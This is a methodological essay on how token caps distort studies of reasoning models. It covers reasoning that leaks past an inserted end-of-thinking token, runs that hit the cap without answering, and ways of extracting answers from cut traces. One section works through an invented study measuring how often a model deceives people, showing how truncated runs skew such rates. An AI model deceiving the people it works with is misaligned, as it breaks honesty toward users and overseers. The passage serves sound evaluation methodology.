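When a model ended its own trace, it never wrote a second closing token. How often it wrote one after a cut also depended on how much reasoning the cut removed. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH500, stopped by DEER, the rate was low when the cut removed less than 20% of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than 90%. In some runs the stopping method found no stopping point before the trace reached a fixed limit of 60% or 80% of the output allowance, depending on the model, and Koh and colleagues closed the trace there. In these runs, which are the closest to an ordinary token cap, R1-Distill-14B wrote a second closing token 13% of the time with DEER and 18% with DynaSoR, and Qwen3-14B never did.

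The text between the two tokens looks like reasoning. When DEER stopped R1-Distill-14B on AIME, runs with a second token had a median of 4,674 tokens before it and 463 after it. "Wait", which these models write when they recheck their work, appeared a median of 22 times before the second token and zero times after it. The models usually put a boxed answer just before they end a trace themselves, and here the boxed answer also came just before the second token.

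Koh and colleagues then compared 168 of these runs with uncut runs on the same questions. The more reasoning the cut had removed, the more text came before the second token (correlation 0.67). The length of the text after that token correlated with the length of the normal answer (0.71). It seems that the model wrote part of the reasoning it would have written anyway, ended the trace itself, and then wrote its usual answer.

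A second token isn't a reliable measure of leakage for every model. Koh and colleagues counted the answers that contained "Wait" and ended within the token limit without a second token. They treat these answers as a small remainder because they made up at most 4.3% of all runs for any model and method. For Qwen3-14B, though, the remainder is larger than the leakage they measured. When DEER stopped its reasoning, the model wrote "Wait" in 70 answers, and only 27 of them had a second token.

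This table compares token counts for full reasoning and for reasoning stopped by DynaSoR, averaged over the five benchmarks. I calculated the last two columns from the averages that Koh and colleagues report.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, full and cut | Answer tokens, full and cut | Fall in reasoning | Fall in all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 5,635 and 2,947 | 769 and 1,127 | 48% | 36% |
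| Qwen3-14B | 5,510 and 2,004 | 822 and 1,786 | 64% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 4,156 and 2,284 | 547 and 1,761 | 45% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B | 4,868 and 2,092 | 636 and 2,055 | 57% | 25% |

Anyone who looked only at the trace would think that R1-Distill-14B had done a little over half of its usual work. In total it wrote 14% less. Qwen3-14B more than doubled the length of its answers, although it hardly ever wrote a second token. (The cut runs had a separate allowance for the answer, so a few very long answers may have raised their averages.)

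### Why the inserted token fails

Koh and colleagues tested one possible reason that a model keeps reasoning after the cap. When a model ends its own trace, the answer tokens may rely on the end-of-thinking token as the signal that the reasoning is over. If they attend too little to an inserted token, the model may continue as though the trace were still open.

To test this, they changed the attention inside the model while it wrote its answer. Attention weights come from scores, one for each earlier token. They added a constant, α, to the score of the inserted token, at every layer and for every token of the answer:

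new score = old score + α.

Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, α = 4 multiplies the odds in favour of the inserted token by about 55. For R1-Distill-14B, stopped by DEER, this lowered the regeneration rate from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average answer length from 1,252 tokens to 667, while accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. The effect is specific to the end-of-thinking token. Adding the same constant to the token that opens the trace, or to one ten places before the cut, did not clearly reduce the leakage, and adding it to the token just before the inserted one made the leakage worse.

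Attention explains less of the leakage in QwQ-32B, whose regeneration rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. When Koh and colleagues gave the model an empty trace that was already closed, it wrote another end-of-thinking token in 60% of runs, whereas the other models almost never did. They conclude that QwQ has learned to reason whether or not the trace is open.

The most useful result for capped experiments is that accuracy fell on the questions where the model had leaked. R1-Distill-14B had leaked on 44 GSM8K questions and got 84.1% of them right. With the extra attention, it mostly stopped leaking and got 68.2% right. On the 99 MATH500 questions where it had leaked, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Accuracy on the questions without leakage rose by a few points. The leaked reasoning had been making up for some of the reasoning that the cut removed, so a capped experiment that lets this model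 answer freely would understate how much the missing reasoning matters.

### The price of a fixed answer format

An experimenter who wants the reasoning to stop can leave the model no room to continue, as Wang and colleagues did with their four-token answers. Changing the text around the inserted token is less drastic, and Koh and colleagues compared several ways of doing so on the same cut traces from R1-Distill-14B:

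| Change at the cut | Accuracy | Regeneration rate | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-thinking token alone | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
| A second end-of-thinking token after it | 73.3% | 4.4% | 761 |
| A sentence before it, announcing the final answer | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| An answer box after it | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |
| Ban on writing another end-of-thinking token | 69.4% | 0% | 2,189 |

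The ban lowered the regeneration rate to zero but produced the longest answers, because the model kept reasoning and could no longer mark where the reasoning ended. A researcher who checked only for a second token would have wrongly concluded that the reasoning had stopped.

The answer box almost removed the leakage without lowering accuracy, but in the experiments by Wu and colleagues a fixed format did lower accuracy in mathematics. The difference probably comes from where the trace is cut. DEER stops a trace when the model is already confident of an answer, so a short answer loses little. Wu and colleagues cut traces at fixed fractions, whether or not the model had an answer, so the model often needed room to keep reasoning.

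An ordinary token cap has one of two faults, depending on the answer format. If the model can answer freely, it may finish its reasoning in the answer, in which case the cap hasn't set the length of the reasoning. If the answer has a fixed format, the reasoning stops at the cap, but the model must choose an option before it has finished reasoning. The fixed format gives a more accurate measure of the truncated reasoning, but its result is further from what the model would say if it had reasoned briefly and finished.

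Putting a sentence before the token looks like a good compromise, since the model can still explain its answer. Qwen3's usual closing sentence, which is almost the same as the one in vLLM's example, serves the same purpose. It closed Qwen3-1.7B's trace in the age question above, but that run still leaked after the first boxed answer. Koh and colleagues tested their sentence on only one model, so we don't know how well it works on others.

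### Models trained to answer under a cap

Some developers train their models to handle having their reasoning cut off. If the training works, the model stops reasoning at the cap and writes a normal answer, so the second assumption holds.

NVIDIA did this for its Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes training examples in which NVIDIA cut the traces abruptly to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and kept the original final answer. Without these examples, the model wrote longer answers to "compensate" for a short trace, and at small budgets it often closed the trace a second time. With them, both problems disappeared. The test used a soft cap that could close the trace up to 500 tokens late, like the grace period in NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA plotted answer length as well as accuracy, so the objection that such plots ignore the answer applies less here.

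The result may not carry over to later models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA cut a random 3% of the training traces to different budgets and again kept the original answers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which covers the whole family, describes the models as trained to answer from a partial trace once the software closes it. Yet when Wu and colleagues tested Nemotron-3-Nano with hard stops, its answers got longer after early cuts, as the other models' answers did. The two tests differ in the model, the questions and the way of cutting, any of which could explain the different results.

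Training can also cause leakage. In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) trained a 1.5B Qwen model on 525 long reasoning traces. When they prompted it for a final answer, it sometimes kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens. With a thinking budget of 256 tokens and 512 more for the answer, 75% of its responses hit the limit. They then retrained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding short correct answers and penalizing unfinished ones. The retrained model used 42% fewer tokens and was about nine points more accurate on GSM8K.

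In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models under a cap, with separate token budgets for the reasoning and the answer. During reinforcement learning, the software ended the reasoning at 1,000 tokens, the model had 1,000 more for its answer, and the reward depended on whether that answer was right. The trained model also worked with other budgets. Before training, their 14B coding model solved fewer than 10% of LiveCodeBench problems at budgets below 4,000 tokens. Afterwards it solved 37.3% with 1,000 tokens each for the reasoning and the answer, and 58.4% with no cap.

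They also tested which part of the output had improved. They let the original 1.5B mathematics model write the reasoning and the trained one write the answer, and the other way round, on AIME 2024:

| Reasoning by | Answer by | 500 tokens of reasoning | 2,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| Trained model | Original model | 3.5% | 20.6% |
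| Original model | Trained model | 10.8% | 21.9% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 13.5% | 24.8% |

At the 500-token cap, the gain came mostly from the answers. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained model writes better solutions from incomplete reasoning. Their experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that the model may have learned to do more of its reasoning in the answer, which could be up to 1,000 tokens long, twice the cap on reasoning. They found that answers on AIME became slightly longer as the budget fell, which fits both explanations.

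At 2,000 tokens, the trained model's reasoning helped almost as much as its answers did. The model seems to have learned to put the useful steps earlier in the trace, which would make its prefixes more like finished short traces.

That improvement comes from changing the model the researcher is trying to study. Even with no cap, the trained mathematics model used 32% fewer tokens on AIME than the original, and its accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.0%. The trained coding model used 37% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench and was about as accurate as before.

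NVIDIA's method raises a different concern. The answers in its training examples came from full traces, but the model saw only the first part of each trace. It therefore learned to give the full trace's answer even when the part it saw doesn't support that answer. This is useful in a product, but in a study of what the reasoning contributes, it could make the answer depend less on the trace than it would without this training.

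A third kind of training teaches the model to plan for a limit that it knows in advance. *Engagement Process* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-8B with budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Without special training, the model averaged about 7,500 tokens under the 1,000-token budget and never gave a correct answer within it. After training with explicit time limits, it succeeded 73% of the time at that budget, and its average output was 421 tokens there and 1,409 tokens under the 8,000-token budget. It stopped without being interrupted, so it produced less reasoning in the sense used here, and it would count as a contract algorithm in the anytime-algorithm literature.

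A cap can also raise accuracy. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA capped the reasoning of a model for images, video and text at about 13,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on a set of visual mathematics problems and from 67.5% to 70.3% on a set of video questions. NVIDIA suggests that the cap ended traces in which the model was repeating itself. The uncapped runs also had a limit on total output, so some may have ended without an answer. In either case, the gain doesn't come from the model needing less reasoning.

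Training a model for caps makes its reasoning more likely to stop where the software stops it, so in that respect the cap limits reasoning more reliably. But capping a trained model is different from having it reason less, and also from interrupting a model that didn't expect a cap. Researchers who want to know how reasoning affects an existing model can't train it for caps and then treat the result as a finding about the original.

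### Counting the tokens after the cut

The remedy is cheap, because the serving software already has the numbers. A study that caps the reasoning should count every token the model writes after the cut and compare the total with the answer that the same model gives to the same question without a cap. If b is the cap, A_cut the length of the answer after the cut and A_full the length of the answer after full reasoning, a rough estimate of the reasoning the model did is

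b + max(0, A_cut − A_full).

Suppose that in the invented run the answer takes 150 tokens after full reasoning (A_full) and 650 after the cut at 500. The estimated reasoning length is then 500 + (650 − 150) = 1,000 tokens, so the cap has removed about 200 of the original 1,200 tokens of reasoning, not 700. Koh and colleagues found that the text after a second end-of-thinking token matches the usual answer in length, which gives some support for subtracting A_full.

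The count has to include text that an automatic scorer would discard, such as comments in a program, working after the first boxed answer, and anything before a second end-of-thinking token. It should also use averages or full distributions, because a few runs can account for most of the leaked reasoning. R1-Distill-14B leaked on 20% of MATH500 questions when DEER stopped its thinking. The median answer was 1,187 tokens in those runs and 223 in the rest, so the median over all runs would have shown almost none of the leak.

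Yang and colleagues' comparison of cut reasoning with Mid-Think passes this test because it matched the conditions on total output. With a cap of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B wrote 2,673 tokens on average, so its answers averaged at least 673 tokens. Koh and colleagues measured 641 for the same model and benchmark after full reasoning. Many of the capped traces must have ended before 2,000 tokens, so the answers must have averaged more than 673, and the cap probably caused some leakage. The comparison already counted those extra tokens.

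The experimenter can treat the cap as the length of the reasoning if the model writes few extra reasoning tokens after it. If the extra tokens nearly replace those the cap removed, the model has reasoned for about as long as usual, so its behaviour could stay the same at every cap even if it depends heavily on the reasoning.

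## Runs that hit the cap without giving an answer

The third assumption behind the simple reading is that every run gives an answer. When a tight cap covers both reasoning and answer, nearly every run can fail to give one. In *The Coupling Tax*, 98.6% of Qwen3-8B's runs on GSM8K hit a cap of 256 tokens.

### Accuracy as a mix of finished and cut runs

Every run either finishes within the cap or hits it, so accuracy under a cap is a weighted average over the two groups. Let ρ(b) be the truncation rate at a cap of b tokens, as defined earlier. Let a_fin(b) be the accuracy of the runs that finish, and a_cut(b) the accuracy of the runs that the cap cuts off. A right answer comes either from a run that finishes or from one that the cap cuts, so

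accuracy(b) = (1 − ρ(b)) × a_fin(b) + ρ(b) × a_cut(b).

The GSM8K accuracies mentioned earlier, 99.0% for finished runs and 31.8% for cut ones, come from Qwen3-8B under a cap of 512 tokens. It finished on 37.4% of the 1,319 questions, which gives

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%,

which is the accuracy that the researchers measured. It has to be, since the formula only rearranges counts from the same runs. With reasoning switched off and the same cap, the model scored 93.1%, and it used 152 tokens on average instead of 460.

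Someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that reasoning makes this model much worse at school arithmetic. But the runs that finished their reasoning did better than the direct answers, and the whole loss comes from the runs that hit the cap. Setting the capped accuracy equal to 93.1% and solving for the share of finished runs gives

(93.1 − 31.8) ÷ (99.0 − 31.8) = 91%.

About nine runs in ten have to finish before reasoning catches up with answering directly. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, about 93% finished, and reasoning scored 93.1%. On five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tests for language models, reasoning scored 45.8% against 66.4% for answering directly at 512 tokens, and 86.0% against 75.1% at 2,048 tokens, with the same model and questions.

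The formula predicts accuracy at other caps only if a_fin and a_cut stay constant, which they don't always do. With values measured at 512 tokens on the BIG-Bench tasks, it predicted the 2,048-token score to within 0.8 points. On MATH500, the accuracy of cut runs rose from 17.8% at 1,024 tokens to 36.5% at 2,048, and the prediction missed by about 12 points.

It may seem odd that a run with no answer can be right 31.8% of the time. The scoring program looked for a boxed result, then for other answer markers, and if it found none it took the last number in the text. Had it marked every cut run wrong, the total would have been 37.0%. *The Coupling Tax* also reports that accuracy falls below 6% without any such help. Cut runs can't explain a figure that low, because the finished runs already contribute 37 points. It probably comes from a rule that accepts only an explicit "Final answer" line,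 which 6.1% of the runs contained. The same outputs therefore score 57%, 37% or under 6%, depending on the rule. (A separate run at the same cap scored 65.2%, so there is a good deal of noise as well.)

### Why finished runs are an easier sample

The gap between 99.0% and 31.8% reflects both the cap and the difficulty of the questions, and the GSM8K figures give a rough estimate of each effect. At 2,048 tokens, nearly every trace finished and total accuracy was 93.1%. If the runs that finished within 512 tokens had the same results under the larger cap, they contributed 37.0 points of that total and the other questions contributed 56.1. These were 62.6% of the questions, so the model answered about 90% of them correctly under the larger cap. That means about 9 points of the 67-point gap come from easier questions, and about 58 from the cap.

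On harder benchmarks, a finished trace is a weaker sign of a right answer. Only 17.8% of the MATH500 runs finished within the 2,048-token cap, and 78.7% of those were right. Accuracy at that cap fell steadily with problem difficulty, from 81.4% on the easiest level to 21.6% on the hardest. *The Coupling Tax* attributes this to the longer traces that hard problems need.

A token cap sorts runs in the same way when the model writes no reasoning trace. With a 256-token cap on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B finished 1,171 answers and got 94.4% of them right. It ran out of tokens on the other 148 and was marked correct on 48 of those (32.4%).

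Dropping the cut runs therefore leaves a sample that changes with the cap. An experimenter who did this on MATH500 would report 100% accuracy at 1,024 tokens, based on a single finished run, and 78.7% at 2,048. Accuracy over all 500 problems rose from 18.0% to 44.0% between those caps, but the experimenter would naturally conclude that longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

The share of cut runs also affects how much methods of answering from a cut trace differ. The four methods Wang and colleagues compared differed by several points with a 500-token cap and by about 0.1 points with a 64,000-token cap, mainly because the larger cap cut fewer runs.

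### What separate budgets recover

One remedy is to give the reasoning and the answer separate token budgets. *The Coupling Tax* tested this on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B. In both versions of the test, the model first tried to answer directly in 512 tokens, and the researchers kept the result for the 216 questions on which it finished. It then reasoned about the other 284. With a shared budget, a trace that hit the limit ended there, while with separate budgets, the software passed the unfinished trace to a second request that had reasoning switched off and its own budget for the answer.

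| Reasoning budget | Traces cut, of 284 | Shared budget | Separate budgets | Direct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 259 | 55.0% | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| 4,096 tokens | 157 | 71.8% | 74.0% | 68.6% |

Separate budgets gained 12.2 points when the cap cut most traces and 2.2 when it cut about half. For Qwen3.5-27B, which writes longer traces, the gain at 4,096 tokens averaged 34.5 points over three sets of 200 questions. But as the last column shows, separate budgets at 2,048 tokens brought the 8B model back only to about the score it would have had with no trace at all. They recovered the missing answers, but the reasoning added nothing measurable until more of the traces could finish.

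On GSM8K the recovery was partial. A 256-token trace followed by a separate answer scored 67.6%, while direct answers scored 87.0%. Answer length may explain the gap. The two-step runs averaged 263 tokens, and a trace cut at 256 tokens averages 255, so the separate answers were probably about eight tokens long, with no further working after the unfinished trace. The direct answers averaged 147 tokens, which is enough for a short but complete solution.

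*The Coupling Tax* also reports a version that reserved the last 256 of 512 tokens for the answer. It scored 56.0%, the same as without the reserve, and the paper presents this as proof that reasoning wasn't using up the tokens needed for the answer. But the average length and the share of runs that hit the cap are also identical in both versions. The reserve should have changed both by ending nearly every trace's reasoning at 256 tokens, so it may never have taken effect.

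### Does unfinished reasoning mislead a model?

Some researchers go further and conclude from capped runs that a partial reasoning trace is worse than none. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on mathematics problems. They asked each model to reason in code, in comments, in both, in ordinary prose, or not at all. They measured how many tokens each model normally used for each way of reasoning, then capped the model at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that number. According to the appendix, the capped tests used AIME problems.

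With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when it reasoned in prose and 53% when it didn't reason. At 30% of its usual tokens, the scores were 7% and 47%. Gemini, limited to 10% of its usual tokens, scored 17% with reasoning and 67% without. Su and colleagues suggest that cutting off the reasoning leaves the model in an inconsistent state, with variables declared but never resolved, and that it then gives answers that contradict its own partial work.

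That explanation applies only if the model answered. The paper describes a token limit and exact-match scoring of the final answer, but no step that closes the reasoning trace at the limit or asks for an answer. It also doesn't report how many runs ended without one. For at least three of the four models, which are closed, the limit was probably an ordinary cap on output. In that case, many runs returned nothing and were counted as wrong.

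Missing answers would explain the scores rather well. Every capped score the paper quotes matches a whole number of correct answers out of 30, so DeepSeek's 17% is probably five correct answers and its 53% sixteen. Suppose that six of the 30 traces were short enough to finish under the cap, that five of those were right, and that the other 24 gave no answer. The score would then be 17% without partial reasoning having caused any wrong answers.

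Gemini's scores of 0% at both 30% and 50% of its usual tokens, when it reasoned in comments, are more telling. A model that can solve 20 of 30 problems with no reasoning should get a few right even from a confusing prefix, so getting none suggests that it hardly ever reached an answer. Su and colleagues found that code held up much better than comments (43% to 47% at the same caps), and they credit the structure of code. But it could equally be that more of the code runs reached an answer.

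Grok's score of 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens is odd, because very few runs could have finished if the limit had covered all its reasoning. Grok may have had information about the limit and reasoned briefly, or the limit may not have applied to its hidden reasoning. Either way, the same nominal cap probably worked differently across models, which may partly explain the paper's robustness ranking.

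A partial trace may still mislead a model. The GSM8K comparison above, in which a model did worse with a 256-token trace than without one, is weak evidence that this happens. A better test would give the model the same partial traces, force it to answer, and compare those answers with its direct answers to the same problems. Without knowing how many runs gave no answer, we can't tell how much of the 36-point gap for DeepSeek comes from misleading reasoning and how much from missing answers.

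### Overflow in code generation

Twist and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it used up its 32,000 tokens while still reasoning, and they did not search the unfinished trace for code. Their reasons were that the model had never moved on to its answer and that raw traces can be hard for users to read.

The overflow rate depended on the task and the model. On EvalPlus, a set of short programming exercises, the larger Qwen models almost never overflowed, while NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of them. Rates were much higher on competition problems. Several models also overflowed often on a task that only asked them to work out a possible input for a short function, so long answers weren't the main cause.

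Twist and colleagues found that 94% of the overflowed runs contained a loop, which they defined as text that repeated for at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. Only 1% of the runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still answered contained one. A looping run would continue more or less forever, so a larger cap would only produce more repetition. Closing the trace at 28,000 tokens and letting the model answer removes little useful reasoning from such a run, and it gives a run that was certain to fail a chance to succeed.

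This helps to explain why several models did better when the researchers closed the reasoning early. NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B gained the most, almost 20 points at a moderate limit. The Llama model trained on R1's outputs went from using about 300,000 tokens per correct answer to 61,000 at its best limit. For models that overflow often, much of the gain in accuracy must come from runs that used to return no answer, although a graph of accuracy rising as the reasoning gets shorter would look like evidence of overthinking.

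OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning, so its reasoning may really have been unhelpful. The larger Qwen models generally kept improving on the hard problems as the limit rose. Qwen3-32B, which rarely overflowed, gained 25 and 30 points from reasoning on the two sets of competition problems. It also lost an average of 17 to 19 points across all the task sets when prompted to be concise or to consider only the key design points. Missing answers can't explain that loss, so it is better evidence that reducing reasoning has an effect than any of the capped results for models that overflow.

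### How the share of cut runs varies

In some settings, runs still hit a generous cap without giving an answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, eight times per question, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the limit.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
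|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 9.17 | 6.81 | 7.92 | 4.58 |
| AMC | 2.26 | 3.46 | 1.66 | 1.81 |
| MATH500 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPQA | 0.19 | 2.34 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The share of runs that hit the cap differs more between benchmarks than between modes. On AIME, the hardest of the mathematics sets, reasoning models hit it more often. Two Olmo 3 models that always reason did so on 10% and 11% of runs, compared with less than 1% for two Gemma 3 models that weren't trained to reason. On the other benchmarks, switching reasoning on mostly lowered the rate. Missing answers can therefore bias a comparison of reasoning on and off in opposite directions on different benchmarks, and pooling the benchmarks hides this. Althoubi recommends reporting the answer rate next to every accuracy figure, and the token budget and truncation rate for each dataset.

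The effect of model size also seems to depend on the cap. Under a 512-token cap, Qwen3.5-27B finished 0.7% of its GSM8K runs and Qwen3-8B finished 37.4%, so *The Coupling Tax* concludes that caps hurt larger models more. Twist and colleagues found the reverse within the Qwen3 family at 32,000 tokens. A tight cap mostly cuts off traces of ordinary length, which were longer for the 27B model, though that model is also from a newer generation. A generous cap mostly cuts off runaway traces, which smaller models seem to produce more often.

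Raising the cap helps where the missing runs were only slightly too long. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which examines how reliably researchers can label problems by difficulty, raised the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens and cut the truncation rate from 9.6% to 3.2%. This barely changed the labels, which agreed across the two caps about as well as they did across two runs at the same cap. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) reduced truncation from 80% to 50% and then 31% by raising the cap in steps, and suggests that truncation tracks the difficulty of the problem at least as much as the cap.

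Studies also need to count runs that hit the cap separately from runs that give no answer, because either can happen without the other. *Retrieved but not ranked* used a model as a judge, and 63.3% of its 2,000 responses hit the cap, even though a program could read a verdict from every one. The researchers discarded the whole condition. In Althoubi's study, the smaller Gemma model gave no usable option letter on 7% of GPQA runs, mostly because it returned a computed value instead, and hardly any of those runs had hit the cap.

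### Missing answers in a study of behaviour

Marking a missing answer wrong makes some sense when measuring accuracy, because the user did not get an answer. Behaviour rates have no such natural default. Suppose researchers give a model 100 chances to deceive someone and cap its whole output at 500 tokens. Forty runs finish, and two of those are deceptive. The other 60 hit the cap before giving an answer.

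- If the researchers count missing answers as honest, the deception rate is 2 ÷ 100 = 2%. This assumes that none of the 60 would have ended in deception.
- If they drop the cut runs, it is 2 ÷ 40 = 5%. This assumes that cut runs would have been deceptive as often as finished ones.
- If they assume nothing about the cut runs, the rate lies between 2% and (2 + 60) ÷ 100 = 62%.
- If they force an answer from each unfinished trace, 18 of the 60 might be deceptive, for a total of 20%. This assumes that the forced answer is the one the model would have reached, and that being interrupted doesn't itself change how the model behaves.

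The assumption behind dropping runs is the easiest to overlook. It fails if deception takes more reasoning than honesty, which is plausible, since the model has to notice the opportunity and weigh it up. Suppose the model would deceive in 12 of the 100 runs if nothing stopped it, and that the deceptive traces tend to be long. A second experiment with a cap of 2,000 tokens might then look like this:

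| | 500-token cap | 2,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Finished runs | 40 | 90 |
| Deceptive among them | 2 | 9 |
| Missing answers counted as honest | 2% | 9% |
| Missing answers dropped | 5% | 10% |
| Possible range | 2% to 62% | 9% to 19% |

Both scoring rules make the model look more deceptive as it reasons for longer, but only because the larger cap let more of the deceptive runs finish. No run changed its behaviour between the two columns. Only the ranges contain the true 12% in both columns. The forced-answer figure at the short cap, 20%, is also too high, and in a real study nobody would know how much of the excess came from the interruption.

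Some evidence suggests that truncated runs behave differently from the rest. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to requests that would shift power, collected about half a million responses with reasoning switched off and a limit of 5,000 tokens. For power-shifting requests in English, models refused in 59% of the responses that hit the limit and 14% of the rest, though the first figure rests on only 17 responses. The figures were 56% and 17% in Swahili but 10% and 14% in Chinese, so the direction of the bias varied by language. Truncation hardly affected the overall results because only 0.44% of responses hit the limit. The rate was much higher in Swahili, at 5.37%, mostly because of two models, which *PowerBench* left out of its comparison between languages.

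Published studies handle such runs in different ways. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, marks a response that exhausts its budget as wrong. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, drops truncated responses from every measure. That removed about 12% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, so the models were compared on different samples. *TAF-MED* (2026), which studies how models' safety refusals change over several turns, includes truncated responses in its main analysis, then repeats the analysis without them. Checking both ways is better than choosing one, but the true rate can lie outside both results if the truncated runs never reached the behaviour being measured.

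A shortcut in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) has the same weakness. It multiplies the truncation rate by the gap in pass rates between truncated and complete runs, and treats the product as the most that truncation could have shifted the result. But the product is only the difference between the average over all runs, as scored, and the average over the complete ones. If 10% of runs are truncated and the gap is 20 points, dropping the truncated runs would move the average by 2 points. If nobody knows how those runs would have ended, though, the pass rate without truncation could be anywhere in a range 10 points wide.

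The width of the possible range always equals the share of runs without an answer, so that share is the most useful number a capped study can report. Reporting it takes almost no work, since the software that runs a model usually records whether each output stopped by itself or hit the limit. A paper should give the share for every cap and every task, and state what the limit covered and which rule scored the missing answers. If it reports a behaviour rate, it should also give the lowest and highest possible values next to the headline figure. If the range is a few points wide, the scoring rule hardly matters. If it is 60 points wide, as in the invented study, the researchers have to either raise the cap or get an answer out of the unfinished traces.

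## Reading an answer out of an unfinished trace

The fourth assumption behind the simple reading is that extracting an answer doesn't change it. In a finished run, the model has written its answer and the experimenter only has to find it. An unfinished trace may contain no answer, so the recorded answer depends partly on how the experimenter extracts it.

Suppose that the cap in the invented run falls in the middle of a sentence that compares the options: "A fits the first condition, whereas B". Six common methods could give different results from the same 500 tokens:

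| Method | Possible record | What it adds or loses |
|---|---|---|
| New request that quotes the prefix and asks for the most likely choice | A | Adds an instruction, and usually rules out "undecided" |
| Started answer, such as "Answer:" | A | Leaves room for a letter and little else |
| Probabilities of the option letters | A 75%, B 25% | Shows the runner-up but ignores every other reply |
| Free text after the end-of-thinking token | B, after 400 more tokens | Allows doubt and refusal, but also more reasoning |
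| Search for the last option named | B | Needs no extra run, but can return an option the model was only considering |
| Second model that reads the trace | Undecided | Can abstain, but brings its own knowledge |

### Asking for a letter

Wang and colleagues sent new requests to five of their models, telling each model not to solve the question or show any work, and to reply with two lines, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. These requests quoted the model's own reasoning in the user's message, where its trace does not normally appear.

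In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) started the answer for DeepSeek's R1 by closing its trace, opening a data field called "answer" and letting the model write a single token. They chose this wording because it most often made the model reply immediately with one of the four answer letters. That is a sensible way to avoid missing answers, but the wording that most reliably produces a letter may not produce the one the model would have chosen. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) borrows the "Final Answer:" wording from budget forcing, with small adjustments for each task.

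Reading the probabilities of the possible answers gives more information than a single reply, and it can replace a lot of sampling. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that when a forecasting model had to answer after an empty reasoning block, these probabilities closely matched the distribution of sampled forced answers (correlation 0.982). Some probability also went to plausible answers that never appeared in 50 ordinary runs.

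*ThinkJev* (2026) extends the method to several cuts in one run. The software copies the model's state at 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, adds a sentence to each copy to end the reasoning, and reads the option probabilities from that copy. The researchers fitted a separate correction to the probabilities at each cut, so a raw probability of 80% after 128 tokens may not mean the same as 80% after 2,048.

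### What a forced choice leaves out

A model stopped partway through its reasoning may not have reached an answer yet, or might decline to give one. A forced choice records one of the options as its answer in both cases.

Option probabilities can hide this. Suppose the next token after the cut is "A" with probability 0.06, "B" with probability 0.02 and some other word, such as "I" or "Neither", with probability 0.92. Researchers usually rescale the letter probabilities to add up to one, which gives A 75%. This looks like a fairly confident choice, but the model would have named an option only 8% of the time. Reporting the total probability of the letters before rescaling would show the problem.

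Forced answers from undecided traces are also unlikely to split evenly. Suppose a cap cuts 100 traces, of which 40 lean towards A, 10 lean towards B and 50 are undecided. If the model guesses A 80% of the time when undecided, the forced answers are 80 As and 20 Bs. If it guesses A only 20% of the time, they are 50 of each, even though the reasoning is the same.

There is direct evidence of such a habit in Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*. They gave six small open-weight models a list of five or seven possible bids in an auction, each with its chance of winning. The right choice is the bid with the highest expected profit:

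chance of winning × (value of the item − bid).

Khaleti and colleagues made the models reason for exactly 768 tokens and took the most likely option letter as the answer. For four of the six models, 40% to 48% of the wrong answers were the highest bid on the list, compared with about 18% if the models had picked wrong options at random. A researcher studying risk-taking might read this as a preference for aggressive bids, and that may be partly right, since some of the tendency toward the highest bid remained when the team changed how they asked for the answer.

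Allowing free text keeps the undecided runs visible. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked for an answer on its own line and counted everything else as a hedge. They calculated their rates from the committed answers only, which brings back the problem of a sample that changes with the cap. Wang and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable replies as wrong.

### Searching for the last number

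Searching the trace for a pattern, such as a boxed result, takes the least compute of any method because the model doesn't have to write more text. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) describes a search that falls back on the last number in the text, and presents this rule as a guarantee that the program can always extract an answer. The researchers also checked some models' results by hand.

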